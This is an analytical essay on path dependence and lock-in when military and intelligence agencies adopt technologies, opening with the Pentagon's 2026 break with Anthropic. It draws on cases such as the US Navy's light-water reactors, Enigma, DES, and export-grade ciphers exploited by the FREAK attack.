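# Path dependence and lock-in when defence and intelligence agencies adopt powerful technologies: historical cases and what they suggest about AI

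## What lock-in means for an army or an intelligence service

Armed forces and intelligence services sometimes find that they cannot drop or change a technology without more expense or disruption than they are willing to accept. Social scientists call this lock-in, and it is hard to predict where it will appear. On 27 February 2026 the US Department of Defense declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, according to a BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). By contrast, the 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain to share intercepted communications still stands.

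Many of the historical cases come from signals intelligence, which is intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, such as radar. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, does this work in the United States, and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does it in Britain. Both agencies also help protect their own governments' messages. For this they use cryptography, the study and practice of keeping information secret or unaltered, usually with a cipher. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

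### The basic terms

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, because early choices limit later ones. Lock-in means that an institution keeps a technology because replacing it would be too expensive, even if it would not choose that technology today. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar distinction, using the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. Britain settled its "gauge war" by an Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and in Jedlička's account the Union victory sped up adoption of the British gauge. This is path dependence, since the country might have ended up with a different gauge if the war had gone differently. Lock-in begins once the track and rolling stock all fit one gauge, because changing it then means rebuilding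 most of the railway. Path dependence can also occur without lock-in, when an early choice shapes later ones but switching remains cheap.

The installed base is the equipment, software and users already committed to a technology. The switching cost is everything an institution must spend, relearn, recertify or risk to change. When a military replaces its radios, the price of the new sets may be the smaller part of this cost. Technicians also have to refit vehicles and aircraft, operators have to retrain, security officials have to approve the new equipment, and for some months some units will be unable to talk to each other.

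Money already spent is not part of the switching cost, because no decision can recover it, but it can still discourage an institution from switching. Jedlička lists sunk costs among the usual causes of lock-in, along with organisational routines, governance arrangements and the need to coordinate with other users. A minister who has defended an expensive project for years risks their reputation by cancelling it, even if cancelling makes financial sense.

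### Supplier, capability and rules

People who complain that an army is stuck with a technology may mean quite different things.

- **Supplier lock-in:** the institution can keep the capability but cannot readily change who provides it. An air force is in this position if only the manufacturer of its fighters holds the design data needed for repairs.
- **Capability lock-in:** the institution can no longer do its work without this kind of technology, whoever provides it. An example would be a navy whose officers have never learned to navigate without satellites.
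- **Rules lock-in:** the legal powers and terms under which the institution uses a technology have become hard to change. A parliament may grant an interception power for a war and then fail, year after year, to find a majority for withdrawing it.

The Pentagon's change of AI models shows the difference between supplier lock-in and capability lock-in, since the department replaced Claude with other companies' models rather than going back to working without any. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, who called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". His remedy was to have several, which is a sound answer to supplier lock-in. It does nothing about capability lock-in and could make it worse, because a service that can always find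 another vendor has less reason to keep people who can work without AI.

The distinction matters in every case that follows, partly because the remedies differ so much. A second supplier can help an air force to repair its aircraft, but making a law easier to change requires a different remedy, such as a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

### A working test

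An army or intelligence service is locked in to a technology when it would not choose that technology again if it started afresh, but cannot abandon it without more expense or disruption than it would accept.

A little notation makes the test more exact. Let V(old) be the value, from today onward, of the technology in place, and V(new) the value of the best alternative, treating the institution in both cases as if it owned neither. Let S be the switching cost. The institution would choose differently afresh if V(new) is greater than V(old). It will stay all the same if the gain from changing is smaller than S. Lock-in is the range in which both conditions hold:

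0 < V(new) − V(old) < S

Nobody can put reliable numbers into this for a cipher or a missile, but it clears up some confusions. An institution that stays with a locked-in technology is not necessarily making a mistake. If leaving would do more harm than good, staying is the sensible choice today, and any mistake lies in the earlier decisions that let S grow so large. Lock-in can also end while S stays the same. A quarrel with the supplier or the discovery of a serious flaw lowers the value of the old technology, which can make leaving worthwhile when it wasn't a year earlier. An institution that could not leave its technology but would choose it again is in a different position, because its dependence becomes a problem only if it changes its mind.

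Long use alone does not prove lock-in. The American M2 heavy machine gun dates from the 1930s, and armies still buy new ones. That may be because the design is hard to improve on, or because they and their allies hold large stocks of its ammunition, and the gun's age does not show which explanation is right. Similarly, the alliance of 1946 may have lasted simply because both governments still want it.

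Better evidence comes from what an institution buys when it equips a new unit from scratch, from replacement programmes it started and abandoned, and from its own estimates of what it would cost to abandon the existing system. Even this evidence needs care, because officials who run a system have reasons to say they would choose it again and to exaggerate how hard it would be to remove.

The answer also depends on who is asked. An intelligence agency may be happy with an interception system that a legislature, starting afresh, would refuse to authorise. For supplier and capability lock-in, the obvious body to ask is the service that uses the technology, and for rules lock-in, it is the body that makes the rules.

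### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known explanation for why institutions do not foresee lock-in and act while leaving is still easy comes from the British scholar David Collingridge. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma of control. Early in the life of a technology people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

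Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but change is very hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people are ignorant early on because a young technology is still changing shape, and its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. If that is right, both halves of the dilemma result from wide use, which teaches people about a technology and also creates its installed base.

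Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) describes it as a web of technologies that depend on each other, so that changing one requires changing many. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) connects it with the economist Brian Arthur's idea of lock-in and lists the other obstacles Collingridge identified. These include competition, the dogmatism of experts, and scale, by which he meant long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A programme to build nuclear submarines would have all four of these features of scale.

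The case studies of scale that Genus and Stirling mention are high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, none of which is a weapon. But Collingridge counted nation-states and regional blocs, as well as firms, among the competitors whose rivalry makes a technology harder to redirect, so his argument extends fairly easily to armed forces.

*my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises a paper in the European Journal of International Relations, later made that extension for nuclear weapons. According to the summary, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy when the bomb was new, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, societies had arranged themselves around the weapons, and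 getting rid of them had become expensive and hard.

This dilemma differs slightly from the one about the motor car. Some people did foresee the harm, but governments lacked agreement, which better forecasting might not have produced. The bomb is also hard to classify under the working test. According to the same summary, many people believe that nuclear weapons make major war less frequent but far more destructive when it comes. A government that believes this might well choose the bomb again, and so would not be locked in by the definition used here, however hard disarmament would be.

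Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little expense. He did not think that better prediction would solve the problem. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that early on, when the advice is supposed to apply, nobody can tell how much of it is worth buying. Croy adds that when time is short, as in the race to the moon, it can be just as reasonable to accept a less flexible technology. The objection is especially relevant to armed forces, which often adopt technologies in a hurry and for reasons that seem good at the time.

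Collingridge's dilemma is best read as a tendency. Liebert and Schmidt point out that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and Croy argues that with most technologies, people can predict some effects while they can still change some features. Path dependence does not make any outcome inevitable either. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares military technology to a door that an invention opens but people decide whether to walk through.

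### How security institutions differ from firms

Economists developed the theory of lock-in by studying markets. A firm that picks a poor technology usually has competitors that picked a better one, so it loses customers until it adapts or goes bankrupt. A defence ministry faces less steady pressure to change, because the legislature funds it and what it produces has no market price. Its nearest equivalent to bankruptcy is defeat in war, which is a rare and terrible way to find out that a system was obsolete. The difference is one of degree, since banks also run decades-old software and a large company can survive a bad choice for years.

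Many weapons and nearly all codebreaking equipment also have only one buyer in a given country. In a consumer market, a losing technology can survive among a minority of users until demand for it grows, but a torpedo design that the navy rejects may have no other customer at home. Its engineers move to other work, and the alternative may no longer exist if the navy reconsiders ten years later.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to notice, and so harder to correct. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge saw official secrecy as one of the obstacles to discovering bias in experts. When few outsiders have clearance, most of the people able to judge a system are those who run it or sell it. The need for expertise has a similar effect even without secrecy. *Nuclear strategy and the development of military technology* (2010), a study of the US Navy's submarine missile programme from the Norwegian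 Institute for Defence Studies, starts from the observation that nuclear weapons require a degree of technical knowledge that tends to limit civilian supervision.

Rivals make changing systems riskier for an army than for a company. A company may lose some sales during the changeover, but an army has to consider that an enemy might attack, and that risk can't be priced into the switching cost. Rivalry can also narrow the alternatives people consider. In Genus and Stirling's account of Collingridge, competitors can become so sure that a certain technology is the future that they compete only to perfect it and stop looking for anything else.

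Some of these features also make leaving easier, which the theory of markets does little to predict. A single buyer can order others to leave with it. When Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, broke with Anthropic, he ordered defense contractors and the firms that work with them to stop doing business with the company altogether, according to Bloomberg. No bank could do that to a software supplier. A government that believes its security is at stake may also pay a switching cost that would ruin a private company.

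## How early adoption feeds on itself: the economic model and the naval reactor

The buying power that lets a government break with a supplier can also create lock-in. Lock-in often results from what economists call increasing returns, where each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) lists four causes, taken from the economist Brian Arthur. A factory that has paid for its tooling can make the thousandth unit more cheaply than the first. Users learn to get more out of a technology, and its makers improve it. Equipment that has to work with other people's equipment, such as a radio, becomes more useful as more people own it. People also try to pick the technology they expect to prevail, which helps it prevail.

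### Arthur's model

The best-known model of the process comes from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), illustrates it with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody joins it. Nobody could predict the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and small payments to individual drivers would not change the outcome afterwards.

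In the model, people replace worn-out equipment one at a time, in random order. Each must choose technology A or B and then keep it. Half prefer A and half prefer B. An adopter gets a base value from the chosen technology, plus a bonus for each person who chose it earlier.

Suppose that A-leaning adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, that B-leaning adopters value B at 10 and A at 8, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1. At first everyone follows their own taste. An A-leaning adopter changes to B only when B's larger following outweighs that taste:

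8 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of B) > 10 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of A)

Once B leads by more than 20, both kinds of adopter choose B from then on, so its lead can only grow. The same happens for A if it leads by more than 20.

Until then the lead follows a random walk, like the score in a coin-tossing game. It rises by one when an A-leaning adopter arrives and falls by one when a B-leaning adopter arrives. Starting from zero, it is certain to reach 21 in one direction or the other eventually, and takes 21 × 21 = 441 adoptions on average. One contest might end after 21 adoptions and another after more than a thousand, and each technology is equally likely to win.

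Suppose B wins with 231 adopters to A's 210. The next A-leaning adopter would get 31.1 from B and 31 from A, so a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 would still persuade that person to choose A. After another hundred adoptions, the gap is 10.1. This is why Arthur argues that small taxes and subsidies stop working after lock-in.

The size of the bonus determines how soon that happens. With a bonus of 0.5 instead of 0.1, a lead of 5 is decisive and the average contest lasts 25 adoptions. With no bonus, people keep following their tastes and the market splits evenly. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In such cases, the technology that has fallen behind recovers. Two technologies can also survive side by side under increasing returns if the bonus levels off early enough.

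A single large customer can decide the contest without intending to, or even knowing that there will be other customers. If a navy orders 21 units of A before anyone else has bought anything, the first B-leaning adopter to arrive will get 10.1 from A and 10 from B, and will choose A, as will everyone after that. The navy's order is only about one-twentieth the size of the average contest. Even an order for 10 units would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to about 74%.

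### The submarine reactor

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applies this theory to nuclear power. Most of the world's power reactors use light water (ordinary water). According to Cowan, light water has a reputation as an inferior technology and dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines.

A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. Ordinary water, called light water, does both jobs, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of the easily split form than natural uranium does. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can run on natural uranium. By the early 1950s the United States had large enrichment plants, built to make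 bombs, and this earlier military investment made light water easier for Americans to choose. Canada had no enrichment plants and developed heavy-water reactors, and Britain and France began with graphite reactors cooled by gas.

Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the US Navy's reactor programme, needed a reactor small enough for a submarine and wanted it quickly. He chose pressurised water, a design that keeps the water in the reactor under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. The navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a pressurised-water reactor after it proved troublesome.

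In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for nuclear energy, assigned Rickover's organisation to build the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station. Rickover's engineers adapted the design of an aircraft carrier reactor that the government had just cancelled. Westinghouse, which had developed the *Nautilus* reactor, also supplied the station's reactor. The station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing electricity in December 1957.

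Government support and commercial discounts then built a market. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) partly credits a demonstration programme in which the commission brought together manufacturers, utilities and reactor designs that had worked as experiments. From 1963 Westinghouse and General Electric also offered complete plants at a fixed price, which removed much of the buyer's risk and won both firms their first full-scale commercial orders. Both firms' reactors used light water, though General Electric's let it boil. The study also credits fast-growing demand for electricity, which made utilities willing to order large plants.

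The United States then exported its designs, offering European utilities loans and enriched fuel for them. France gave up its gas-cooled reactors in 1969 and built pressurised-water reactors under a Westinghouse licence. Britain persisted with gas cooling for much longer, but its newest operating station, Sizewell B, uses pressurised water. Canada kept heavy water and sold reactors to several countries, including India, South Korea and Romania, so light water never fully displaced the alternatives. Several manufacturers competed to sell light-water reactors, but this competition did not reopen the choice of design.

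Arthur's model fits this history only roughly. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Britain had opened its gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956, a year before Shippingport. If only power stations count, the early leader lost. The model can explain the result if experience from submarines counts towards light water's lead, which is plausible because the same engineers and the same company worked on both. But then the number of adopters is a poor measure of a lead when one of them is a navy with a large development budget.

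Rickover had reasons for his choice of reactor. Arthur's working paper describes a kind of case more common than random choice, in which people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and then the conditions change after users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. One of Arthur's examples is FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s. With reactors, the use changed from submarines, which need a compact power source, to power stations on land, which need compactness much less.

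The navy itself is probably not locked in under the test used here. Every American nuclear submarine since the *Seawolf* has had a pressurised-water reactor, but there is little sign that the navy would choose differently if it started again. If the choice was a bad one, electricity companies and their customers paid for it.

### Whether another design would have been better

The case against light water is about engineering. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors run hotter and turn about 40% of their heat into electricity, compared with about a third for light-water reactors. Canadian heavy-water reactors need no enrichment plant, and their operators can replace fuel without shutting them down.

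The alternatives have a mixed record in practice. Britain ordered Dungeness B, the first of its advanced gas-cooled stations, in 1965, but it produced no electricity until 1983. The only large gas-cooled station in the United States, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, closed in 1989 after about ten years of poor reliability. Heavy water is expensive to produce. But a design that engineers have built only a few times will have more faults than one they have built a hundred times, so these failures may have happened because the alternatives lost out early. Arthur makes the same point about steam cars. If a technology improves with use, its superiority today does not show that it was the better choice at the start.

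The same reasoning makes Cowan's suggestion of inferiority hard to establish. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis use the term "hypothetical path dependence" for the similar claim that electric cars would now be better than petrol cars if manufacturers had spent the twentieth century improving them. They object that no evidence could refute this claim, because nobody knows what engineers would have learned.

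The Soviet Union did not buy its reactors from Westinghouse, yet it also used pressurised light water in submarines and power stations, alongside graphite reactors of the kind that exploded at Chernobyl. This suggests the design had real merits, but it is only partial evidence, because Soviet engineers knew of the American choice and had submarines of their own to power. The US Navy's head start explains well why light water spread so fast and so far, but the evidence that the world would have done better with gas or heavy water is much weaker.

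### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

A similar dispute surrounds the most famous example in this literature, the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's account, the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. The Remington company made about a thousand of the machines, employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that a later layout, patented by August Dvorak, was so much faster that retraining a typist paid for itself in ten days. He thought the market had moved "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

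Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *Path Dependence* (1998) that most claims for the Dvorak layout go back to August Dvorak himself. He was the lieutenant commander in charge of a US Navy study that supposedly proved the layout's superiority, a study they call "transparently rigged". Other tests found little or no advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis add that a company with many typists could have retrained them and kept the benefit, whatever layout everyone else used. A navy could have done the same, so the failure of large employers to switch is some evidence that the gain was small.

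They argue more broadly that people use "path dependence" for three different claims. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, because the path taken was as good as any other. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it. Third-degree path dependence is a remediable error, meaning that people knew enough to choose better and had a workable way to do so, but did not. They argue that only the third kind is a failure. They accept that the first two are very common, but think the third is rare in markets.

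Lock-in as defined here can be any of these except the harmless one. Whether it is a failure depends on what the people who made the early choice could have known. By this standard, the civilian reactor is at worst a second-degree case, because nobody in the 1950s had enough experience with any design to know which would produce the cheapest electricity.

Liebowitz and Margolis also criticise the model. They take a table of payoffs from Arthur in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. After thirty adoptions the payoff is 13 for either, and after a hundred it is 20 for A and 34 for B. Everyone chooses A because B, with no adopters, still offers only 4, and together they miss the larger gains from B. But this requires adopters who can foresee only their own immediate payoff. If they knew that a hundred others would follow, they might all choose B from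 the start. It also requires that nobody owns B. An owner could sell it cheaply at first, or even pay people to take it, and recover the money from later customers.

Their best evidence is the contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders. Sony's Betamax reached American shops about two years before VHS. But VHS tapes could record for longer, which mattered to people who wanted to tape a film or a football game, and within months VHS was selling better. In Arthur's terms, buyers' preference for longer tapes outweighed the advantage Betamax gained from its existing users. A head start can evidently fail to produce lock-in when the newcomer offers something customers value and can easily recognise.

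The reactor manufacturers behaved much as this theory predicts. They offered fixed-price contracts to reduce the financial risk of adoption for early customers. But they were selling the design that had already benefited from the navy's development work, so the contracts increased that design's lead. A firm with a better reactor would have had to match the offer and make up for years of publicly funded development.

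Military buyers also help to fill a gap in Arthur's model. Liebowitz and Margolis ask why anyone would adopt a technology first if later adopters always get more from it. Armed forces often have a reason to go first. For example, a navy that wants submarines able to stay submerged for weeks will not wait for electricity companies to improve the reactor.

### Why politics corrects errors less well than markets

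Pierson accepts much of Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about firms and products. He agrees that a policymaker can reasonably ask whether an error was remediable, but a historian who wants to know why neighbouring countries ended up with different arrangements also has to study the unavoidable errors. His larger objection is that the mechanisms by which markets escape bad paths are weak or missing in politics.

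One of these mechanisms is learning. Governments pursue many aims at once and have no measure of success as clear as a firm's profits. Even when officials see that a policy is failing, they may be unable to tell which part is responsible. People also tend to absorb information that fits their beliefs and discard the rest, so a mistaken view can persist despite considerable evidence against it.

Politicians have short time horizons too. Pierson quotes David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, who did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Switching costs come immediately, while the benefits arrive years later, often under someone else. A defence minister who replaces a tolerable communications system will pay for it out of this year's budget and answer for every fault during the changeover, but a successor will get the better radios.

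Political institutions are also designed to be hard to change. Politicians expect to lose power one day, so they write rules that their opponents will find difficult to undo, even if those rules also constrain them. Citizens cannot set up a rival legislature in the way that investors can usually set up a rival to a badly run company.

Pierson's argument applies unevenly to armed forces. It concerns institutions and policies much more than equipment, so it bears most directly on rules lock-in. Pierson also names international relations as an area of politics where models of competition are useful, and an army, unlike a pensions ministry, has foreign rivals to compare itself with. Governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path by command, as Britain did when it adopted metric measures. Pierson regards that as an easy case because the main problem was getting people to change at the same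 time, and switching costs were fairly low.

The two sides are closer on this point than their dispute suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis write that where the state or the military controls the proceeds of an economy, people who would gain from an improvement may have no way to pay off those in charge, and bad arrangements can last a long time. They have despots in mind rather than procurement offices, but they limit their optimism to voluntary exchange, and few decisions about weapons or interception powers are made that way.

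### What it is worth to wait

An institution may do better to delay a choice that would be hard to correct if it proved wrong. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the reasoning in 1974 for the development of natural areas, where building can destroy something that nobody can restore. When better information is on its way, an irreversible decision gives up the chance to act on it.

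Suppose an army can adopt a new system now and gain 2 from it immediately. Later, the system will bring either a further gain of 10 or a loss of 10, with equal probability. If the army waits, it gives up the 2 but learns which it will be before deciding whether to adopt.

| Choice | Total if the result is good | Total if the result is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way out | 12 | −8 | 2 |
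| Wait, and adopt only if the result is good | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Adopt now, and leave free of charge if the result is bad | 12 | 2 | 7 |

An official who looks only at the averages for adoption would see that irrevocable adoption earns 2, which is better than nothing, and would go ahead, giving up the 5 that comes from waiting. Adoption with a free exit earns 7, the most of any option. Since irrevocable adoption earns only 2, the exit alone is worth 5.

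Leaving usually has a cost. If that cost is 4, adopting now and leaving after a bad result is worth 5 on average, the same as waiting. If it is higher, waiting is better. Once it reaches 10, the army does no better by leaving than by putting up with the loss. An institution should therefore try to estimate the switching cost before signing the contract.

The same arithmetic can justify haste. If adopting at once earned 8 instead of 2, irrevocable adoption would be worth 8, while waiting would still be worth only 5. A navy that believes a rival is close behind may be in that position. Real institutions do not know the odds or the payoffs, which is also why they find it hard to budget for Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable.

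The example assumes that the army will learn the result whether or not it adopts. In Arthur's model much of the learning comes from use, so if every buyer waits for someone else to go first, that learning never happens. A buyer can avoid this with a trial small enough to undo. The US Navy did something close to this when it put a sodium-cooled reactor in one submarine, the *Seawolf*, while building others with pressurised-water reactors. When the sodium-cooled reactor performed poorly, the navy could replace it without changing the rest of the fleet, although the work kept the submarine out of service for nearly two years.

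## Cipher standards that outlast their security

A cipher works only when the sender and the receiver both use it. The US Navy could replace the reactor in the *Seawolf* without changing any other ship, but if it had installed a better cipher on that submarine alone, the crew would have been unable to communicate with the rest of the fleet.

Organisations usually add a new cipher beside the old one. For some years, upgraded devices carry both and use the new one with each other. They keep the old cipher switched on for partners that have not changed yet, so organisations cannot retire it until the slowest partner has changed. Suppose a headquarters exchanges messages with 100 units, and each unit has a 99% chance of being ready by a certain date. If those chances are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 units it is below 1%. In Arthur's model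 of increasing returns, every earlier adopter makes a technology more attractive, but here only the partners a user has to reach matter.

Leaving the old cipher switched on is also dangerous. Two devices that support several ciphers have to choose one at the start of each connection, before their messages are encrypted. In a downgrade attack, an enemy alters these first messages to try to make both devices use the weakest cipher they share. A strong new cipher may therefore not protect people whose equipment still accepts the old one.

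### Enigma

Germany's Enigma machine used rotors and a plugboard to scramble each letter typed on its keyboard. The receiver had to set up a machine the same way, using a printed list of daily keys. According to Crypto Cellar's *Enigma Development and Production History*, factories delivered 35,616 plugboard machines to the German armed forces, less than half the often-quoted figure of 100,000.

The Germans had repeated warnings that the Allies were reading Enigma messages. In late 1939, after conquering Poland, they found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a study declassified by the NSA. They tightened procedures, raised the number of plugboard connections from six to ten, and did not pursue the matter further. In September 1941 Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, asked whether the enemy had the cipher. The naval staff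 replied that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question", according to a Naval Submarine League article, but began an investigation. In August 1943 an agent in the Navy Department in Washington reported that the Allies were currently reading the U-boats' orders. The naval command preferred to blame radar and treason. Ratcliff finds in *Delusions of Intelligence* that the many internal inquiries all certified the ciphers as secure.

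The investigators had a reasonable argument. With ten connections and a choice of three rotors from five, an operator could set the army's machine in about 1.6 × 10²⁰ ways. Trying them all at a million settings a second would take an enemy five million years. The Allies instead guessed a phrase in the message and used machines to rule out every setting that contradicted the guess. German cryptologists had thought of mechanical attacks, but in 1940 they doubted that the Poles could have carried out such a large task. Secrecy made the evidence harder to put together. Meyer reports that the naval command apparently never heard about the Polish decrypts, and that the high command of the armed forces never saw the report from Washington.

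Officers who trusted Enigma would have chosen it again, so by the working test they were mistaken rather than locked in. Some of their experts were less confident. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, quote the cryptologist Dr Fricke, who recalled "a storm of protest" whenever anyone asked the army to change a system. In 1942 the experts told the army's signals staff that an enemy could solve all the army's hand ciphers, and the staff answered that Germany had so far won all its battles with those ciphers.

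An air force upgrade shows how hard it was to change only some of the machines. In January 1944 the air force introduced a new reflector, the part that sends the current back through the rotors, which operators could rewire. According to Crypto Museum's *Umkehrwalze D*, this might have defeated the British codebreakers if every machine had used it. But only some units received it, and they still had to communicate with the others, so both groups used the same daily keys. Once the British had worked out the day's key, the new reflector gave them little trouble.

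Weierud and Zabell doubt that Germany could have replaced its machines on a large scale during the war, given the shortages and the confusion at the front. But a better rotor was ready for production in February 1943, and officials put off the decision because they still thought Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended. The British Army changed all its systems in 1942 after capturing a German interception company in North Africa. Meyer concludes that it generally takes a shock to bring about a completely new cipher system.

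### The Data Encryption Standard

The United States adopted its first public encryption standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had asked for proposals in May 1973 and received few. According to a later Senate Intelligence Committee review, the bureau asked again in August 1974 and also sought the NSA's help in judging the candidates. IBM submitted the design that became DES.

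The NSA influenced both the key length and the inner workings of DES. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. According to the encyclopedia article *Data encryption standard*, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. At 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of the machine that broke DES in 1998, trying every key would take about 52 minutes for a 48-bit key, nine days for 56 bits and six and a half years for 64.

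| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |

The agency also changed the S-boxes, the tables that DES uses to replace one group of bits with another. It gave no reasons, so critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method that compares the encrypted forms of slightly different messages. DES proved unusually resistant to it, and IBM later confirmed that its designers had known of the method in the 1970s. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), the NSA's Dickie George told a conference that year, "We had to change the S-boxes", and explained that the agency wanted them to withstand practical attacks. So the agency strengthened the design but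 also shortened the key, which made trying every key the cheapest way to break DES. This favoured whoever could afford the most hardware.

NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short official history, mentions two public workshops on the proposal in 1976. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two of the inventors of public-key cryptography, warned at the time that the key was too short. In 1977 they estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key in about a day. This looks like what Liebowitz and Margolis call a remediable error, since people knew about the problem and a longer key would have solved it. But the NSA also had to read other countries' messages, so it may not have seen the short key as an error.

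Banks then built DES into cash machines and payment networks. In the mid-1980s the NSA wanted to drop DES because its wide use had made it a tempting target, and offered secret designs of its own as replacements. Banks and other users objected that they had no adequate alternative, and the bureau renewed the standard in 1988. Eleven years after helping to create the standard, the NSA could not withdraw it. Banks were locked in to the standard rather than to a supplier, since many companies sold DES equipment and a bank could switch between them while still using DES.

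In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine had tried about a quarter of the possible keys. Volunteers had already found a DES key in 1997, using thousands of computers over several months, but the new machine showed that a modest organisation could do it alone.

In 1999 NIST limited DES to older systems but gave their owners no firm date to stop using it. It approved a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in 2001 but did not withdraw DES until 19 May 2005, six years and ten months after the foundation's demonstration. The broken cipher and its replacement were therefore both official standards for more than three years.

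Many users moved to triple DES, which applies the old cipher three times. It encrypts with one key, decrypts with a second and encrypts again with a third. The decryption step made the change easier. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave ordinary DES, so a new device could still communicate with an old one. Manufacturers could also reuse their existing chips and software.

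NIST allowed triple DES for encryption until 31 December 2023, seven years and four months after researchers showed in August 2016 that an attacker who recorded enough traffic from one long connection could recover parts of it. The attack was possible because triple DES had inherited the small blocks of DES. Counting from the 1998 break of DES gives 25 years and five months, but that exaggerates the delay in dealing with a known danger, because the key search that broke DES was not feasible against triple DES.

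### Export-grade ciphers

The US government also kept ciphers weak by limiting exports. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the NSA largely controlled cryptography policy until the 1970s, and export controls were one way to limit the spread of cryptography. In the 1990s software companies could freely sell strong encryption at home but generally had to sell a weaker version abroad. For web browsers this usually meant 40-bit keys for the message and 512-bit keys for RSA, the public-key method that set up the connection. RSA keys have to be much longer because their security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. The weakness of these exported ciphers was public knowledge, unlike that of the ciphers sold by Crypto AG, the Swiss company that the CIA secretly owned.

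An American website had to accept both versions to serve foreign visitors, so programmers built the weak "export-grade" options into the standard web server software. The government lifted most of the limits in January 2000, but many server operators never switched the options off. The options seemed harmless because modern browsers did not request them.

In March 2015 researchers announced the FREAK attack, short for "factoring RSA export keys". The attacker intercepted a browser's opening message and changed it into a request for export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug in several popular browsers made them accept it even though they had asked for something stronger. Factoring the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same key until someone restarted them, so factoring it once could open many connections.

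A University of Michigan team scanned web servers and found that 36.7% of those with certificates trusted by browsers were vulnerable when the attack became public, including the server for the NSA's website. The government had imposed the limit partly so that it could read foreign traffic, and the limit was still exposing American sites fifteen years after it ended.

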